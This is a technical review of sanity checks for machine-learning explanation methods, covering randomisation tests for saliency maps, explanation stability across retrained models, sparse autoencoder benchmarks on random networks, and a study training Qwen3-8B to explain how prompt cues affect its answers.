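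They got similar results with MNIST digits next to a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to use. In a third task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its maps again looked different from a random network's.

The evidence consists of example maps that the reader compares by eye, without similarity scores. It is still enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It also suggests that the method fails when an image has only one object. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, so it can remove an object that the network has learned to disregard, but an image with one object contains little to remove.

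The plain gradient also passed these tests. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, with suitable tasks, the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

The type of data seems to matter too, though the evidence is less clear. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* applied Integrated Gradients to photographs (with Inception) and to film reviews (with BERT). On photographs, the maps kept much of their structure after randomisation. Leaving out the final multiplication by the input roughly halved their SSIM, so much of the similarity came from the photograph itself. On text, the explanations changed almost completely with or without the multiplication. Each word is represented by a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers, so positive and negative scores can cancel.

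The paper concludes that attributions are more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images. But it used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text, and the choice of measure could explain the difference. With Spearman rank correlation, the typical value after randomisation was close to zero for both. The experiments were also small, with at most ten examples of each type of data.

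### Does it help to compare the calculations?

*Playing the Network Backward* responds to the 2018 test by comparing how a method reaches its scores rather than the scores themselves. It describes the backward pass as a set of random paths from the output to the pixels, with probabilities that depend on the weights, and measures the Hellinger distance between two networks' path distributions. For the gradient and a common form of LRP, this distance was large from the first randomised layer onwards.

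The LRP maps on VGG-16, however, still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after complete randomisation, and the paper's own maps on an image transformer had a correlation of 0.45. The same version of LRP was the best method on VGG-16 in the pixel-flipping test, so the conflict that Binder and colleagues found in 2022 remained in 2026.

The large distance between the paths is weak evidence in the methods' favour, because it depends on how the hidden units are numbered. If we swap the two hidden units of the two-pixel classifier, every path from the "left" logit goes through a different unit. The distance is then 1, its maximum, although the outputs and the correct explanation haven't changed. Even without this problem, users see only the map. The paper accepts that an unchanged map isn't good enough for debugging just because the calculation behind it depends on the weights.

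### Using the test as a minimum check

Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect, not to compare methods. The evidence supports their advice against ranking methods, since the order changes with the task and with how the maps are scored.

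A yes-or-no check still needs a threshold. If any change counts as a pass, the check rejects almost nothing. The maps from all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, including those from Guided Backpropagation. If the maps must become completely unrelated, the check will reject faithful methods, because a random network still responds to the image.

*GNN-VIEW* offers a better standard. It compares the trained network's explanations with those of five random networks, and also compares the random networks' explanations with each other. The similarity among the random networks' explanations shows how much two explanations have in common just because they come from the same input and architecture. If the trained network's explanation is as similar to the random ones as they are to each other, it shows no sign of what the network learned. In the paper's weather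 forecasts, the trained network's explanations were always less similar to the random networks' explanations than those were to each other.

Even a clear failure counts against a method only if the trained and random networks should have different explanations on the task used. *GeoXplain* describes passing as necessary for a trustworthy attribution, but that is true only under this condition. The explanations may not need to differ when the image is a single digit on a black background. Tasks with a second object that the model should ignore are fairer.

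*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of apple leaf diseases, shows how much the test's result depends on these details. It randomised a classifier from the top down and measured rank correlations between the maps from before and after on 40 images.

| Layers randomised | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Final layer and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

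The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because its maps changed little in the first two steps. But most of the trained layers were still in place then, and a faithful map of the pixels could well have kept much of its pattern. With the whole network random, the two methods' results are much closer. Whether 0.26 is too high depends on how similar the SmoothGrad maps of two random networks would be on the same leaves.

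## Should an explanation change in proportion to the model?

Most changes to a model are much smaller than replacing its weights with random numbers. Someone who fine-tunes or compresses a model would like its explanations to change in proportion to the model. This is a stronger requirement than passing the randomisation test, and whether an explanation method can meet it depends on how we measure the change in the model.

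### A relation between two distances

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write an explanation's sensitivity to a model change as the distance between the explanations of the original model $f$ and the changed model $f'$ for the same input $x$. Call this distance $d_E$, and the distance between the models $d_M$. Proportionality then requires two positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that

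$$a\,d_M(f,f')\;\le\;d_E\big(E(f,x),E(f',x)\big)\;\le\;b\,d_M(f,f')$$

The right-hand limit means that small model changes bring only small explanation changes, and the left-hand limit means that large model changes bring large ones. The randomisation test checks only the left-hand limit, at one extreme, and usually without measuring $d_M$.

In the two-pixel classifier, swapping the units greatly changed the weights and adding the bias greatly changed the outputs, but the correct gradient stayed the same in both cases. The left-hand limit can therefore fail whether $d_M$ compares weights or outputs. If $d_M$ is an output divergence, the right-hand limit can fail too. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function of one input changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes the gradient by up to 10.

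Such ripples have less effect on occlusion scores. The score for feature $j$ is $f(x)-f(x_{-j})$, where $x_{-j}$ is the input with that feature hidden. If no output changes by more than $\epsilon$, whether the input is complete or partly hidden, no score changes by more than $2\epsilon$.

Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), prove a version of the right-hand limit that uses weight distance:

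$$\mathbb E_x\lVert\nabla_x f(x;\theta)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta')\rVert\;\le\;L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

$L$ is the average sensitivity of the gradient to the weights along the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The argument only works with a smooth activation function, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off.

The limit holds for each pair of models, but $L$ varies so much between pairs that weight distance poorly predicts how much the explanations change. Meyer and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median, using data from before 2012. They either fine-tuned each network on the full dataset or retrained it from the same starting weights.

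| Weight decay | Weight distance, fine-tuned | Gradient change, fine-tuned | Weight distance, retrained | Gradient change, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

With a weight decay of 0.001, retraining moved the weights more than twice as far as fine-tuning, but changed the gradients only slightly more. The retrained network in the last row moved a little further than the fine-tuned network in the first, but its gradients changed only about 1/70 as much. Smaller gradients may explain part of this difference, because strong weight decay shrinks the weights and probably the gradients too.

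### Two models that agree on all the data

The models $f_1=x_1$ and $f_2=x_2$ have identical outputs on a dataset in which $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so every output divergence on this dataset is zero. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, and no constant $b$ satisfies $1.41\le b\times0$. The models do differ on the input (1, 0), where $f_1$ returns 1 and $f_2$ returns 0.

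Agreement on the data therefore doesn't determine the explanation. Every model of the form $cx_1+(1-c)x_2$ gives the same outputs on this dataset, so the gradient could just as well be (5, −4), and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the possibilities. Nearly equal features cause almost the same problem. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ typically differ by 0.01, so do the outputs of $f_1$ and $f_2$, but the gradients are still 1.41 apart.

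Some methods do give both models the same explanation. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every order, and averages how much each one changes the output. There are two common ways to supply values for the features it hasn't yet added. The scores below are for the input (1, 1), and both features average zero over the data.

| Method | Scores for $f_1$ | Scores for $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
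| SHAP, missing feature drawn independently | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SHAP, missing feature inferred from the known one | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The last method satisfies the right-hand limit here because it runs the models only on inputs like those in the dataset. For the same reason, nobody could use it to find out which feature either model relies on.

The gradient may be unstable, or it may reflect a real difference that the chosen inputs miss. The case for calling it unstable rests on the needs of people who have to act on explanations. Meyer and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a rejection and works to raise it. The lender then updates the model, and the credit score becomes the main reason. If the old and new models make the same decisions about nearly everyone, the applicant has good grounds to call the first explanation arbitrary.

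The two gradients may reflect a real difference, since each is exactly right about its own model. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) cites a pneumonia classifier that relied on details such as a metal token in the X-ray, which showed which hospital the image came from. On images from the original hospitals, a model that relied on the token could appear to perform as well as one that relied on the lungs. The two would perform differently at a new hospital, so a difference between their explanations would be a useful warning.

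The choice depends partly on which changes to the input we care about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, whose effects the attribution scores must predict within a tolerance. If we always change $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) predict the effects equally well for both models, whereas if we change one feature alone, only the correct gradient predicts them. But for masking, the definition also requires that the model saw masked inputs in training. A model trained only on equal features never saw the input (1, 0), so training did nothing to shape its behaviour on the input that shows which gradient is correct.

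*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that if two models have different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. Raising $x_1$ by 0.5 changes $f_1$ by 0.5 and leaves $f_2$ unchanged, and the reverse holds for $x_2$, so the difference in top features is real. If the explanations differed but the sensitivities didn't, the explanation method would be at fault. For gradients, the check is nearly circular when the input change is tiny, because the gradient already measures that sensitivity. Larger changes make a better test.

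### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

Retrained networks show how often this happens. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the seed that sets the starting weights. For the same person, they compared the five features with the largest scores in different networks. Agreement is the average share of those five features that two networks have in common and score with the same sign. The chance column gives the agreement expected from random scores. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

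| Dataset (number of features) | Agreement by chance | Agreement, SmoothGrad | All five match, SmoothGrad | Agreement, DeepSHAP | All five match, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (6) | 0.42 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.92 | 63% |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 57% | 0.85 | 39% |
| Home equity loans (23) | 0.11 | 0.65 | 6% | 0.75 | 18% |
| German Credit (70) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.68 | 11% |
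| Default Credit (90) | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0% | 0.82 | 29% |

The explanations overlap much more than they would by chance, but a person given a list of five reasons would often get a different list from a network trained with another seed. Averaging several networks helps. With four networks in each average, the share of complete matches for SmoothGrad on home equity loans rose from 6% to 25%. The explanation then describes the average, so this is useful only to someone who also uses the average to make predictions.

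More agreement between different networks' explanations doesn't necessarily mean better networks. When Ley and colleagues added noise to each network's first layer and averaged many noisy copies, the explanations could keep getting more alike even as the noise lowered the networks' accuracy.

Watson and colleagues measured consistency by training a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the pair's consistency is $1-2\,|M-0.5|$, which is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. They varied the seed, the order of the training data and the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off).

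For SHAP explanations of handwritten digits, the consistency was 0.07 for a plain network, 0.03 for a small convolutional one and 0 for a ResNet-18. It was 0.33 for networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training has a single best solution, reached 0.94, so the measure is high when retraining hardly changes the model.

A score near zero means that the explanations are easy to tell apart, but the differences between them may still be small. If one network always gave a certain pixel a slightly higher score, a classifier could separate the two sets perfectly. Watson and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy but not their individual answers. The X-ray networks were right about 76% of the time, so two of them could disagree on almost half the images. Some of the differences in explanation may therefore reflect different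 predictions.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, removed part of that problem by comparing attributions only where two networks predicted the same class. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy than varying the other two, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, their attributions also generally agreed least, though on images the source of randomness mattered less. The number of networks close to the best accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

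Two models can predict the same classes and still compute different functions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP scores for pairs of models whose predicted classes matched, making 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rated the same defendant as high-risk, but the main reason according to the SHAP scores was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear model. Scores agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types.

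Exact SHAP scores depend only on the data distribution and the model's function, so if two models have different scores, their functions must differ somewhere. The models may assign different probabilities to the same class or behave differently on combinations of features that the dataset lacks. The two-feature example contradicts Thackshanaramana's further argument that two tree-based models that agree on more and more data must end up with the same SHAP scores. A tree that splits on $x_1$ and a tree that splits on $x_2$ can agree on unlimited data, yet the rank correlation between their scores is −1 when SHAP draws the missing feature independently.

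How much an explanation changes depends on the explanation method as well as on the models. Meyer and colleagues retrained networks on home equity data with slight noise added, and compared the top five features before and after. All five matched for 90% of people with SmoothGrad, but for 1% with the plain gradient. Subhash and colleagues note in their survey that people can also deliberately alter a model so that its explanations change while its accuracy hardly does.

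### Do the same weights matter to the prediction and the explanation?

Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), tests proportionality inside a single network. Tan proposes that the weights that most influence a prediction should also most influence its explanation. The model distance is the change in the network's confidence, $\Delta P$, on the one image being explained.

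Tan groups a layer's weights into channels, generates 10,000 random masks, and sets the weights of the masked channels to zero. For each mask $i$, Tan records $\Delta P_i$ and the rank correlation $r_i$ between the explanations from before and after. If $m_{ik}$ is 1 when mask $i$ keeps channel $k$ and 0 when it removes it, the channel's two totals are

$$S^{\text{pred}}_k=\sum_i(1-\Delta P_i)\,m_{ik},\qquad S^{\text{expl}}_k=\sum_i r_i\,m_{ik}$$

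A channel gets a high total for the prediction if keeping it tends to preserve the prediction, and likewise for the explanation. The consistency score is the rank correlation between the two lists of totals, averaged over layers. A parallel test uses 5,000 masks that hide regions of the image instead of weights. Each test includes random explanations as a control, which should score about zero.

When Tan hid image regions in tests with a small network on handwritten digits, every method except GradCAM had an average score above 0.6. Masking weights gave much lower scores, from 0.14 for GradCAM to 0.32 for Integrated Gradients, with Guided Backpropagation at 0.29. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, most scores fell sharply. When Tan hid image regions, LRP fell from 0.61 to −0.01, GradCAM scored 0.05, and DeepLIFT, a fast approximation of Integrated Gradients, scored highest at 0.35. When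 Tan masked weights, Guided Backpropagation fell from 0.29 to about 0.02, and LRP did no better than the random control.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also had the best weight scores on photographs of traffic signs. However, Tan used a different architecture for each dataset and, for the larger networks, only some of the layers. Any of these differences, not only the harder images, could have caused the collapse.

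The scores compare the order of the changes, not their size. Suppose removing three channels lowers the confidence by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the explanations before and after each removal correlate at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The order matches perfectly, although the explanation barely changed even when the confidence fell by 0.6. This may be why Guided Backpropagation came second on handwritten digits despite failing the randomisation test.

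The formulas also sum scores that they should average. A channel that more masks happen to keep gets a higher total in both lists, so an explanation that never changed would score somewhat above zero on average. Testing with a random map redrawn for every mask can't show this bias, but testing with a fixed map, such as the output of an edge detector, would.

Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of ImageNet photographs from a vision transformer. Integrated Gradients and GradCAM did well on both the ratings and the consistency score for image regions, while DeepLIFT, the best method on CIFAR-10, did poorly on both. With only five methods, this is weak evidence that ratings and consistency are correlated, and it concerns the plausibility of explanations rather than their faithfulness.

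### Correlating the two changes

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) examines whether explanations change more on inputs where the model's output changes more. It uses 45 pairs of models, drawn from five classical model families, three small datasets and three changes of settings per family. For each test input, it measures the change between the two models in the score for one class, $\Delta f(x)$, and in each feature's occlusion score, $\Delta\phi_j(x)$. Coupling is the correlation, over the test inputs of one pair, between $|\Delta f(x)|$ and the total change in occlusion scores, $\sum_j|\Delta\phi_j(x)|$.

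The average was 0.81 for random forests, 0.44 for support vector machines, 0.42 for nearest-neighbour classifiers, 0.39 for logistic regression and 0.17 for gradient boosting. Several pairs exceeded 0.95. Hemmat and Fatemi interpret a high value as a sign that the explanations changed along with behaviour.

But some of the correlation is there by construction. Subtracting one model's occlusion score from the other's gives

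$$\Delta\phi_j(x)=\Delta f(x)-\Delta f(x_{-j})$$

so the change in every feature's score contains the change in output. To see how much this can matter, suppose that the output changes at $x$ and at each partly hidden input are unrelated random numbers from the same normal distribution. There is then no pattern for an explanation to find, yet the expected correlation is about 0.86 with the 13 features of the wine dataset, 0.92 with the 30 features of the breast cancer dataset and 0.95 with the 64 pixels of the digits. In real models, hiding one feature often makes little difference, so $\Delta f(x)$ and $\Delta f(x_{-j})$ largely cancel and the built-in correlation can be much weaker.

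One of the highest correlations, 0.956, comes from two support vector machines trained on the wine data that differ only in how the software sets the reach of each training example. One uses $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, and the other uses $1/(d\times\text{variance})$. Hemmat and Fatemi had already scaled the data to a variance of 1, so the two formulas give the same number. The models can therefore differ only by rounding error, and the correlation is probably between rounding errors.

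Hemmat and Fatemi also check whether the changes in the feature scores add up to the change in output. The average gap between the two was exactly zero for five pairs. These include nearest-neighbour classifiers that differ only in their search algorithm and find the same neighbours. The zeros confirm that unchanged models get unchanged explanations, but they aren't evidence about small real changes.

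A fairer test could compare the observed correlation with the correlation from unrelated models, or correlate changes in the explanation with changes in the output on a separate set of similar inputs.

### A graded test

A better test would vary the size of the change and measure both distances each time:

1. Choose the inputs, the explanation method and a score for comparing explanations that keeps their signs. Explain the unchanged model twice, to see how much the method varies by itself.
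2. Perturb the trained network at about eight strengths, from barely measurable noise to complete randomisation, with several random draws at each strength.
3. Measure the total variation between the original and changed models on the chosen inputs. Measure it again on inputs that separate features which usually occur together, like (1, 0) in the two-feature example.
4. Retrain the network from several other seeds and make the same measurements, as a baseline.
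5. Repeat the test with two controls that ignore the model, a fresh random map each time and the output of an edge detector.
6. Plot the change in explanation against the change in output, with the spread at each strength.

When we plot the change in an explanation against the change in the model, the two measures should scale the same way. For small perturbations, the length of the change in an explanation grows in proportion to total variation, and one minus the correlation between two explanations grows in proportion to KL divergence. If we plot the length of the change against KL, which grows with the square of the perturbation, even a perfectly proportional method will produce a curve that flattens out. The curve will also level off at large changes whichever measures we use, because explanations that are already unrelated can't become more so.

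| What the plot looks like | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Starts near zero and rises steadily | The explanation follows the model, at least for this kind of change |
| High even for the unchanged model | The method adds random noise of its own |
| Zero for the unchanged model, then a jump at the smallest perturbation | The method is reproducible but erratic, as gradients of deep ReLU networks can be |
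| Low at every strength, like the edge detector | The map comes mainly from the input or the architecture |
| Retrained networks far above the curve at the same output divergence | The networks rely on different features, or the method is unstable |

The first three rows could have equally good scores if the only score were taken after complete randomisation. For the last row, the cross-model sensitivity check and the second set of inputs can both help decide between the two explanations. If the retrained networks' outputs also differ much more on inputs that separate the usual combinations, the difference is probably real.

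Random noise tests only random directions in weight space, so adding fine-tuned checkpoints to the plot would help show how explanations change when the model is updated. Testing eight noise strengths, with five draws at each, on 200 images requires only 8,000 explanations per method, compared with a million per layer for Tan's test on 100 images.

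## Do such tests work for explanations of language models?

Researchers designed the randomisation test for image classifiers, and most recent versions for transformers also use images. *qZACH-ViT* compares six attribution methods on 28 inputs before and after completely randomising an image transformer. The rank correlations between the old and new maps ranged from −0.16 to 0.16, so every method passed by that measure. However, the highest-scoring tenth of the patches still overlapped by 23% for Integrated Gradients and 26% for attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of successive layers), compared with the 10% expected by chance.

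People also explain language models with attributions, by scoring the words of a prompt. But much recent work relies on sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's hidden activations as a combination of labelled features, and on self-explanations, which are the model's own accounts of what influenced its answers. Neither gives a map of scores that we can compare pixel by pixel, so researchers have had to adapt the test.

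### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. One hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It takes the activations $x$ from one layer of a language model and computes

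$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The function $f$ sets most entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping the total strength of the features low:

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

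Suppose the activations are pairs of numbers and the features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single feature. Some versions keep only the $k$ strongest features instead of using a penalty.

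Another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Researchers judge the result by scores such as these:

| Score | What it measures | Value with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures | 0 |
| Auto-interpretability | How well a language model can predict from the label where the feature is active | 0.5 |
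| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a few, can detect a concept such as a person's profession | 0.5 |
| Causal editing | Whether editing features changes one fact (the country Paris is in) and leaves others alone (the language people speak there) | About 0.5 |

The last value is 0.5 because the score averages two success rates, one for changing the chosen fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

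None of these scores compares the learned features with the features the model really uses, because nobody has a list of those.

### Random networks with interpretable features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the logic of the randomisation test to these scores. They trained a separate autoencoder on each layer they studied, both in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and in several altered versions of each model. To measure auto-interpretability, they sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to predict whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

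| Version of the model | Does each token keep the same input vector? | Auto-interpretability for Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | High |
| All weights random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Yes | Similar to trained |
| The same, but with the trained input and output token vectors | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Original weights from before training | Yes | Similar to trained |
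| Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token appears | No | Close to chance |

The score was high with random weights and real text, but close to chance with trained weights and meaningless input. It therefore depended much more on whether the tokens had consistent vectors than on whether the network had been trained. Reconstruction scores for the network with random weights were also broadly closer to those of the trained model than to those of the version with meaningless input.

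The similarity was strongest in large models. In the smallest ones, random networks had relatively low interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the score clearly distinguished random one-layer transformers from trained ones. They repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the 70-million-weight model.

A random network can have interpretable features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, $x=Dz$, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a sparse combination of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that a random network with ReLUs can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

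The features themselves did differ. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a feature in layer 20 was active on the word piece "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and "stark raving". In the trained model, a feature in layer 8 was active on phrases about economic development. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation, which is higher when it is spread over more tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to only one token and 2.08 nats for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. It rose in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy doesn't by itself show that a feature is good, since entropy was also consistently high for the version with meaningless input. But only trained models had features that were both active on many different tokens and easy to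 predict from their labels.

Heap and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder for every network and compared the average scores, not the features. Their result is evidence against treating a high average score as proof that the features reflect something the model learned, and they claim no more than that. It does not show that sparse autoencoders fail the randomisation test the way Guided Backpropagation did, by producing nearly the same map for trained and random networks. A feature that detects "Stark" in a random network may correctly describe that network's activations.

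The labels were sometimes poor even when the features were simple. For example, the label for the "Stark" feature describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling procedure. One of Heap and colleagues' own checks supports this explanation, because autoencoders with very few features reconstructed Pythia-1B's activations much worse, but their interpretability scores hardly changed.

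### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the language model keeps its trained weights and part of the autoencoder is random instead. This tests whether the scores depend on what the autoencoder learned. The paper compares fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each feature is active.
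- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature is active are random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per autoencoder and 500 million tokens of training text. According to the paper's summary, the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

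No single restricted version achieved all three results. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, whose causal editing score was only 0.55. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. This frozen decoder's directions were also drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they contained some information about the model.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction, but a direction can be useful without reaching the feature. If a random direction $r$ is at right angles to a feature $f$, it can move to $0.8r+0.6f$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $f$. By comparison, two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

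The paper also reports what happened when the limit was stricter. The second column below extends the calculation to each limit.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles to the start | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
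| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sparse probing score hardly depended on how far the directions could move. The causal editing score fell most when the directions could not move at all, to only slightly above 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing. This suggests that the learned part of the directions matters for editing, although the poor reconstruction could also have lowered the score.

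Causal editing is even less informative at the other two locations, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so restricted versions could match them without making any useful edits.

Korznikov and colleagues tested each difference for statistical significance with three seeds per version. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for sparse probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the results as a whole, but many of the gaps are so small that a good score alone is weak evidence of what the autoencoder learned.

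Some of the scores are also too noisy to show small differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each score five times on one unchanged autoencoder, trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sparse probing with one feature, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so the noise could hide a real advantage, although averaging over three seeds reduces the noise somewhat. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowered the smallest reliable difference to 0.004. Repeating the frozen comparisons with this version would give a clearer answer.

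Chanin found worse problems with two other common scores, which measure the effects of removing features. In some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, so an untrained autoencoder could score higher than a trained one.

### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

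Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Based on the frequencies in the paper, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for roughly 50 to 59% of all the times a feature is active. An autoencoder could therefore describe much of the data correctly and still miss nearly every rare feature. That is a serious fault if people want to use the autoencoder to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

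Rarity can't be the whole explanation. When every feature was equally common, the same three types recovered almost none of the features but explained about 67% of the variance. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. It had no such advantage on real activations, where its restricted versions again scored close to the fully trained version.

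More specific tests can separate learned features from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used autoencoder features to predict the results of clinical trials. Predictions of whether a trial would be completed were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate with learned features than with random directions, and the uncertainty range (−1.2 to 4.9) included zero. But a significantly larger share of the learned features had names that passed verification. The study also picked the best single feature for each attribute of a trial using half the trials, then tested it on the other half. Random directions scored 0.22 and learned features scored 0.18 higher on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

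### Training a model to explain its own answers

A language model can also generate an explanation of what influenced its answer. Such an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's current behaviour, which may have changed since the training data was collected. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by making small changes to Qwen3-8B.

Their explanations concern a cue, which is a part of the prompt that might affect the answer. For example, a multiple-choice question might include the hint that the answer is A. The model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The experiment had five steps:

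1. Ask the original model each question with and without the cue, and record both answers.
2. Write the correct explanation for each pair of answers. If the model chose A with the hint and B without it, the explanation is that the answer would change to B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give these explanations, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its ordinary answers and the original model's.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model the questions again, and write a second set of correct explanations from its current answers.
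5. Ask the fine-tuned model for its explanations, and compare them with both sets.

The training in step 3 minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log p_{\text{new}}(\text{explanation})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})\big]$$

with $\lambda=1$ in the main experiments. Two measures describe the result. Behavioural match is the share of questions on which the old and new models agree both with the cue and without it. Explanation match is the share of the new model's explanations that are exactly right for a chosen model, which can be the old one or the new one.

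The penalty kept behaviour close to the original but did not prevent all change. The useful cases are those where the change altered the explanation, because a model that had merely memorised its training data would still give the old one.

| Task | Cue | Explanations that followed the new behaviour, where the two differed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A hint that suggests an answer | 79% |
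| Judging who is at fault in a Reddit story | An instruction before the story | 82% |
| Answering or refusing a request | A statement of the user's role | 63% |

On the multiple-choice task, 88% of all explanations were right for the new model and 78.5% for the old one, although every training example described the old model. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old model's behaviour better than the new model's.

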